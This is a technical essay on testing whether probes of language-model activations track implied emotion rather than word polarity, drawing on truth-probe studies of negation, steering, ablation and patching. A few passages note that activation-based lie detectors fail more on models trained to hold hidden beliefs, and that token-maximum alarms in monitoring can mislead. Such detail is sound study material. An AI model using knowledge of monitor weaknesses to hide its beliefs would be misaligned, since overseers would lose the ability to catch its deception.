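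Detection of emotional text levelled off between layers 3 and 6 on Keeman's vignettes, but these don't solve the problem because their words match the emotions they convey. The geometry of the emotion vectors isn't a reliable guide either. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the similarities among emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones, even though they describe the scores changing from reflecting words to reflecting context across those same layers.

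Transfer between different kinds of text is more informative. Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment directions from template reviews had the most effect on real reviews in layers near the middle of the model. Maheswaran and Desarkar compared emotion vectors built from different text collections in Gemma 2 9B. The vectors had little in common in early layers, where some pointed in opposite directions, but they became similar from the middle layers onward. This is a reason to avoid the lowest layers, but it doesn't show where implied emotion overtakes the words, because the two mostly agree in all these collections.

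The direct solution is to choose the layer and token with the highest $E-L$ on one group of crossed sets and test that choice on another. The second group is essential because picking the highest of many scores inflates the result. Suppose the true $E-L$ is zero everywhere and each estimate has a standard error of 0.4. If a researcher tries 32 layers at 5 tokens and the 160 estimates are independent, the highest will average about 1.1. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation would be smaller, but not zero.

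The overtaking layer $\ell^{*}$ also needs a confidence interval, because a chance dip of $E$ below $L$ in a high layer moves it up to the layer after the dip. Resampling the sets many times and recalculating $\ell^{*}$ each time shows whether the estimate stays within a layer or two or varies across half the model.

### What averaging over tokens hides

Pooling saves the researcher from choosing a token, but it mixes tokens that could reflect the implied emotion with tokens that could not. Here are invented effects at one late layer for "Great, the car is dead."

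| | Great | , | the | car | is | dead | . | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.07 |
| $E$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.79 |

At the full stop, $E$ is two and a half times $L$. Averaged over all seven tokens, however, $L$ is higher, because five of them come before the news about the car. In "The car is dead. Great.", the praise affects only the last two tokens, so $E$ would have the higher average. Averaging could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model recognises irony in two passages with the same meaning.

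Taking the maximum over tokens is even riskier. Later tokens cannot lower the score at "Great", so the opening praise may determine the result for the whole sentence. A monitoring system that raises an alarm whenever any token exceeds a threshold has the same problem.

Averages are safe for this purpose if they cover only tokens that come after both cues and are the same in all four versions. A neutral closing sentence such as "It was a Tuesday" would supply several. Averaging over those tokens reduces noise without favoring the cue that comes first.

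### Which overtaking layers are known

Measuring an overtaking layer requires scores for all four versions, in every layer, at the same token. None of these experiments meets all three conditions:

| Phenomenon | What the layer results show | Overtaking layer |
|---|---|---|
| Negation in GPT-2 small | most scores at the negated word change sign between layers 1 and 10 | a rough range at best |
| Negation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | the score at the emotion word falls to near zero by the late layers | not measured |
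| Good or bad marriage before a party | late layers keep a difference in the shared text | not measured, no gloomy event for comparison |
| Safe or dangerous dose | late layers respond to the danger | not measured, since the user's emotion doesn't change |
| Opposite feelings in two people | late layers retrieve a named emotion when the person comes up again | not measured |
| Ironic praise | no known layer-by-layer test | not measured |
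| Concealed feeling | no known layer-by-layer test | not measured |

The results for GPT-2 small come closest to locating the layer where implied emotion overtakes the words. If negation reverses both positive and negative words in this model, and the last two layers don't undo the reversal, that layer for those words is after layer 1 and no later than layer 10. Even this range is uncertain without matched affirmative sentences.

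## Finding out why a probe fails

Suppose a happiness probe gives "Lena was not happy" a higher score than "Lena was not sad". The probe has followed the words, but the model may still have processed both sentences correctly. There are several possible explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of results in a few simple tests:

| Explanation | Human raters agree | Model's answer about Lena | New probe, same layer and token | New probe, elsewhere in the passage |
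|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item is ambiguous | no | hard to interpret | hard to interpret | hard to interpret |
| The model misread the item | yes | wrong | fails | fails |
| The emotion lies along another direction | yes | right | works | may work |
| The researcher read the wrong layer or token | yes | right | fails | works somewhere |
| The model works out the emotion only when asked | yes | right | fails | fails |

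It makes sense to run the tests in the order of the columns, since the early ones take little effort and the later ones depend on them. Patching comes last because it tests whether the model uses what a probe has found. The best-documented parallel is truth probes, which use a model's activations to score whether a statement is true.

### Asking the model who feels what

Once raters agree on an item, the researcher can ask the model about it, naming the person: "Does Lena feel good or bad?" The question should come after the passage, because a question placed before it could change the passage's activations. Attention is causal, so a later question leaves those activations unchanged, and the answer and the probe score reflect the same processing of the passage.

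The answer margin is

$$M=\log P(\text{good})-\log P(\text{bad}),$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for each answer. A model may prefer one answer whatever the passage, so the useful quantity is the difference in $M$ between "not sad" and "not happy". If the model gets this difference right in most sets, misreading can't explain a probe that fails in the same sets.

A wrong answer is less conclusive. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, note that truth probes are often more accurate than a model's own answers, and argue that the two can disagree for several reasons. A right answer also has limits, because the model may combine "not" and "happy" only when it processes the question, in which case no token in the passage would encode Lena's emotion.

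### Truth probes on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a truth probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell. They trained small neural networks on activations from the 60-layer model LLaMA 30b and tested them on a topic missing from the training data. They then negated the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

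| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, some negations in training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |

When the training data contained no negations, five of the six results on negated statements were worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that such probes may learn a property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation". But a probe that learned exactly that property would classify every negated statement as false and be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.373 suggests that the probe partly ignored "not" and classified the rest of the statement. If it had ignored "not" completely,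 its accuracy would have been about 0.19, which is 1 minus its 0.81 accuracy on facts. An emotion probe that scores "not happy" as happy makes the same mistake.

They also tested contrast-consistent search, which uses pairs of opposite statements without truth labels. It trains a probe to give the two statements in each pair confident and opposite scores. At the last layer, the probe had learned to detect negation. It gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each were true.

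Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for the failures on negated statements. They model the activation of a statement as

$$\mathbf{h}\approx\boldsymbol{\mu}+\tau\,\mathbf{t}_G+\tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P ,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product $\tau p$ is the truth of the claim without its "not". For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" is true, so $\tau=1$ and $p=-1$. The product is −1, which is correct for the false claim that "dos" means "enemy".

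In affirmative statements, $\tau$ and $\tau p$ are always equal, so a probe trained only on them learns the mixture $\mathbf{t}_G+\mathbf{t}_P$. Bürger and colleagues separated the two vectors by training on both affirmative and negated statements. In LLaMA3-8B, scores along $\mathbf{t}_G$ distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Scores along $\mathbf{t}_P$ had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones, meaning that false negated statements almost always scored higher than true ones. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral models.

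### The same account in two dimensions

The equation carries over to negated emotion words if $\tau$ stands for the implied emotion and $\tau p$ for word polarity. Then $\mathbf{t}_G$ corresponds to the earlier vector $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{t}_P$ to $\mathbf{a}$. Suppose that activations have two numbers, with $\mathbf{t}_G=(2,0)$ and $\mathbf{t}_P=(0,3)$, and that $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is zero:

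| Sentence | Activation | Score on a direction fitted to affirmative sentences | Score on a direction fitted to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena was happy | (2, 3) | 3.6 | 2 |
| Lena was not happy | (−2, 3) | 1.4 | −2 |
| Lena was not sad | (2, −3) | −1.4 | 2 |
| Lena was sad | (−2, −3) | −3.6 | −2 |

The difference between the affirmative sentences is (4, 6), so a direction fitted to them points along (2, 3) and mixes the implied emotion with the polarity of the word. It misclassifies both negated sentences. With all four sentences, the word polarities cancel and the difference of means points along (1, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

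This account is still a hypothesis for emotion probes. None of the negation experiments on GPT-2 small or Claude fitted the equation to emotion items, and irony or opposing perspectives might not follow the same geometry as negation. Two dimensions may also be too few. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the space for truth has at least two, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models are not exact opposites.

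### Fitting a new probe at the same place

The researcher can test whether the emotion lies along another direction by fitting a new linear probe at the layer and token where the old one failed. The training data should include both the contradictory items and their ordinary versions. In contradictory items alone, word polarity is always the opposite of the implied emotion, so a probe can succeed by detecting the polarity and reversing it. In the two-dimensional example, a direction fitted only to "not happy" and "not sad" points along (2, −3) and gives "happy" a score of −1.4.

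Levinstein and Herrmann describe a similar problem. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about stocks can make good forecasts by reversing his advice, but those forecasts don't express the uncle's views. When all four versions appear in equal numbers, a probe that follows only the emotion word, directly or in reverse, gets half of them right, and so does a probe that detects only "not".

The new probe also needs testing on topics, templates and kinds of contradiction that were not in its training data. Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions from activations and found that a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. When they trained such a probe on affirmative and negated city statements, it failed on other topics, so it must have used features specific to cities. An emotion probe could likewise learn features of promotions or weddings, and these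 tests would show whether it had.

The number of negations in the training data may matter more than the fitting method. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to a much larger affirmative set, and accuracy on negated facts still reached only 60.1%. Bürger and colleagues used equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements from several topics. With this training, plain logistic regression was right 94.6% of the time on a new topic, slightly more than their own method (93.9%). Their method did better on lies that a model told in role-play (94%, compared with 79% for logistic regression).

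Even so, a detector that works on one kind of lie may not work on another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests in which every activation-based lie detector did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models prompted to lie.

If the new probe works where the old one failed, the next step is to compare it with a probe fitted only to ordinary items from the same sets. If that probe also fails on contradictory items, the ordinary training data is probably the cause, as in the two-dimensional example. If it succeeds, the problem is more likely to be the old probe's particular texts or recipe.

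Much of the difference between how a model represents positive and negative texts can lie outside a single sentiment direction, so another direction could also matter. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared positive and negative versions of 221 events in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They found a sentiment direction shared across tones and audiences, but removing it typically left 83% to 91% of the length of the difference between the representations of a positive text and its negative counterpart. Some of the remainder surely reflects different wording, but part of it varied systematically with tone and intended audience.

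A control from work on harmful statements can test whether a new probe really responds to negation. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, trained contrast-consistent probes on pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. They then checked whether a probe contradicted itself. If it gives the safe statement a probability $q$ of being true and the harmful one $r$, and the probabilities for "Yes" and "No" add to 1, their contradiction index is

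$$qr+(1-q)(1-r).$$

The score is high when the probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both. A low score shows that the probe is consistent, but not that it is accurate, because a probe that accepts every harmful statement and rejects every safe one also scores near zero. A probe that merely detects "not" can also score low. To prevent such a probe from classifying well, Sadiekh and colleagues put "not" in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so it could classify only about 53% correctly.

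They also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by an average of 0.32, while switching between negated and reworded pairs changed it by 0.07, so the probes were responding to the negation and not just to an extra token. The equivalent emotion item is "Lena was ttt happy", which should score close to "Lena was really happy". If it scores as low as "Lena was not happy", the probe may be responding to the interruption. An odd string can have its own effects, so a researcher should try several.

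### Moving to other layers and tokens

If the new probe fails too, the researcher can fit one at every layer and at every token after the last relevant cue. Studies of truth probes suggest this is worth doing. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52 to 60 of 60, at the token before the full stop. Bürger and colleagues probed LLaMA3-8B at the final token in layer 12 of 32, where true and false statements were furthest apart. The two studies also used different models, probes and training data, so the choice of layer may not explain their different results, but a researcher who had tried only late layers could not rule out that explanation.

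The choice of token can matter as much. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to think about truth and lies helped significantly. A closing question about Lena could help an emotion probe in the same way, but the model might infer her emotion because of the question, so success after it wouldn't show that the emotion was available during the passage.

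If no linear probe works anywhere in the passage but the model still answers correctly, the model may combine the cues only when asked, or it may store the emotion in a form that no single direction captures. Fitting a linear probe to the tokens of the question can help distinguish these explanations. If that probe works, it would support the first explanation.

### Emotion directions from GoEmotions

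Even when a probe works, researchers may learn little from it about how the model reaches its answers. Khan and colleagues studied this problem for a November 2026 workshop, using two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They built eight emotion directions from 7,417 labelled Reddit comments in the GoEmotions collection and compared them with sentiment directions fitted to tweets and film reviews.

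The eight directions span seven dimensions, out of 896 in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger one. These seven dimensions contained 41% to 67% of the squared length of the sentiment directions, compared with about 1% or less for random sets of seven. A classifier given only the eight emotion scores classified 88.7% of tweets correctly in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one, compared with 91.7% and 93.5% when given the whole activation. The emotion scores therefore contained most of the sentiment information that a linear classifier could use on tweets.

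To test steering, Khan and colleagues combined the directions into one axis from negative to positive emotions and added it to the model's activations. The original axis affected the model's verdict less than the strongest of 50 random directions. After they removed the main component of neutral text, the axis affected the verdict more than all 50, even though the cleaned emotion scores were slightly worse at classifying tweets. A likely reason is that one component accounted for over 99% of the variance in neutral activations. A trained classifier can learn to offset such a component by weighting the eight scores, but a fixed steering direction can't.

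Khan and colleagues also removed the seven dimensions entirely. This lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 points, compared with 0.8 and 0.5 points for random dimensions. However, the emotion dimensions held a larger share of each activation, so removing them disturbed it more. When the disturbances were made equal in size, removing emotion dimensions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random ones. The extra loss on film reviews was 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

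Finally, they asked whether emotion scores add anything to the model's own sentiment output. One classifier used only the margin between the model's log-probabilities for "positive" and "negative", and another also used the eight emotion scores. The table gives the gain in accuracy from adding the scores, in percentage points:

| Training texts | Test texts | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
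| tweets | tweets | +6.26 | +1.55 |
| film reviews | film reviews | +1.04 | +0.10 |
| film reviews | Amazon reviews | +1.58 | +0.04 |
| tweets | Amazon reviews | +0.52 | −0.30 |

The two gains of 0.10 points or less are too small to distinguish from zero. On the 20,000 Amazon reviews, the emotion scores helped the smaller model modestly. They didn't help the larger one, and made it slightly worse after training on tweets. The scores thus contained plenty of sentiment information, but little of it improved on the larger model's output when the domain changed.

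Khan and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. They also didn't separately test negated, ironic or two-person items, so the directions could have produced these results by tracking word polarity.

### Reading, steering and use

Three claims about a direction are easy to confuse. A direction tracks implied emotion if its scores follow the experiencer's emotion when the words suggest a different one. It steers the model if adding it to activations changes the output. The model uses it if the differences that normally occur along it, without steering, affect the answer.

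The two-dimensional example shows how a direction can steer the model without reading emotion correctly. Suppose the model's answer about Lena depends only on the first number, which represents implied emotion. Adding the flawed direction (2, 3) raises that number, so the model describes Lena as happier. But the same direction scores "not happy" above "not sad" because it gives more weight to word polarity than to implied emotion.

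Successful steering in real models also can't show whether a representation tracks emotion or the words that usually express it. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, trained a module that changes the emotion a model perceives in a text while preserving the text's meaning. They derived their emotion space from neutral sentences and rewrites that expressed a given emotion. The words and the emotion usually agree in such rewrites, so the space could represent either one and still give good control over the output.

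A probe can also be accurate on contradictory items when the model doesn't use the direction it reads. If the model's answer depended on a third number that happened to rise and fall with the first, the direction (1, 0) would pass every reading test, but changing activations along it wouldn't change the answer.

A model can also use a direction that fails to steer it. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, built a sentiment direction from about 450 short emotional paragraphs and removed it at every layer and token. Accuracy on film reviews fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 37.2 points, to about chance, in Qwen3-8B. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point. But adding the sentiment direction during text generation steered only Llama and Mistral models, not Gemma or Qwen, even though removing it had lowered accuracy most in Qwen3-8B.

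Removal is better evidence of use than steering, but it is still indirect. It may put the model in a state that no ordinary sentence produces, and it doesn't show whether the lost information concerned the words or the implied emotion. Radwan also says that these results did not come from a counterfactual intervention, in which a researcher would replace the value with one from another input.

### Patching between contradictory items

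The missing test is to exchange only the emotion component between two contradictory items and measure the change in the answer about the experiencer. The researcher runs the model on "After the call, Lena was not happy", followed by the question about Lena, and then on the version with "not sad". With $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ for the emotion direction at length 1, the patched activation is

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}_{\text{PN}}+\left[(\mathbf{h}_{\text{NP}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{PN}})\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}\right]\hat{\mathbf{d}} .$$

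This replaces the emotion score of the "not happy" sentence with that of the "not sad" sentence and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the direction represents implied emotion and the model uses it, the answer margin $M$ should rise.

The pair has to be contradictory. If the change is small, its effect on the answer is roughly

$$\Delta M_{\text{direction}}\approx k\left[s(\text{NP})-s(\text{PN})\right],$$

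where $k$ measures how strongly steering along the direction affects the answer. For the flawed direction in the example, $k$ is positive but the score difference is −2.8, so the patch makes Lena seem less happy, although it comes from the sentence in which she is happier. Patching from "sad" to "happy" would move the answer the right way with either direction, because the score difference is positive for both.

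The formula also shows why the sign isn't enough. Any direction that reads correctly and steers even slightly will move the answer the right way. To find out how much the model relies on it, the researcher should also copy the whole activation and compare the effects:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\Delta M_{\text{direction}}}{\Delta M_{\text{whole}}} .$$

In an invented example, the margin $M$ is −2.0 for "not happy" and 1.5 for "not sad". Copying the whole activation raises $M$ for "not happy" by 2.8, and copying only the emotion component raises it by 0.7. The share is 0.7/2.8, or 25%, so the model uses the emotion direction, but most of the effect comes through other directions.

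The choice of token affects this comparison, because the question's tokens can attend to "not" and "happy" without going through the full stop. If copying the whole activation at the full stop hardly changes the answer, the share measured there means little, and the researcher should then patch every token from the emotion word onward.

One important control is to make changes of the same size along random directions, which should have little effect on the answer. Another is to check that the effect is specific to the right person. After a story in which Anna gets Ben's promotion, patching the emotion component at the second "Anna" should change the answer about Anna much more than the answer about Ben. If both answers change equally, the direction probably represents the passage's general tone.

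Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Tigges and colleagues swapped activations along one sentiment direction, but only between ordinary film reviews. Bürger and colleagues left interventions on their two truth directions to future work. The closest experiment, in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), moves a premise's representation along a truth direction and measures whether a related sentence's representation moves along the same direction. An emotion experiment should instead measure the model's answer about the person, because another probe score could change without affecting what the model says.
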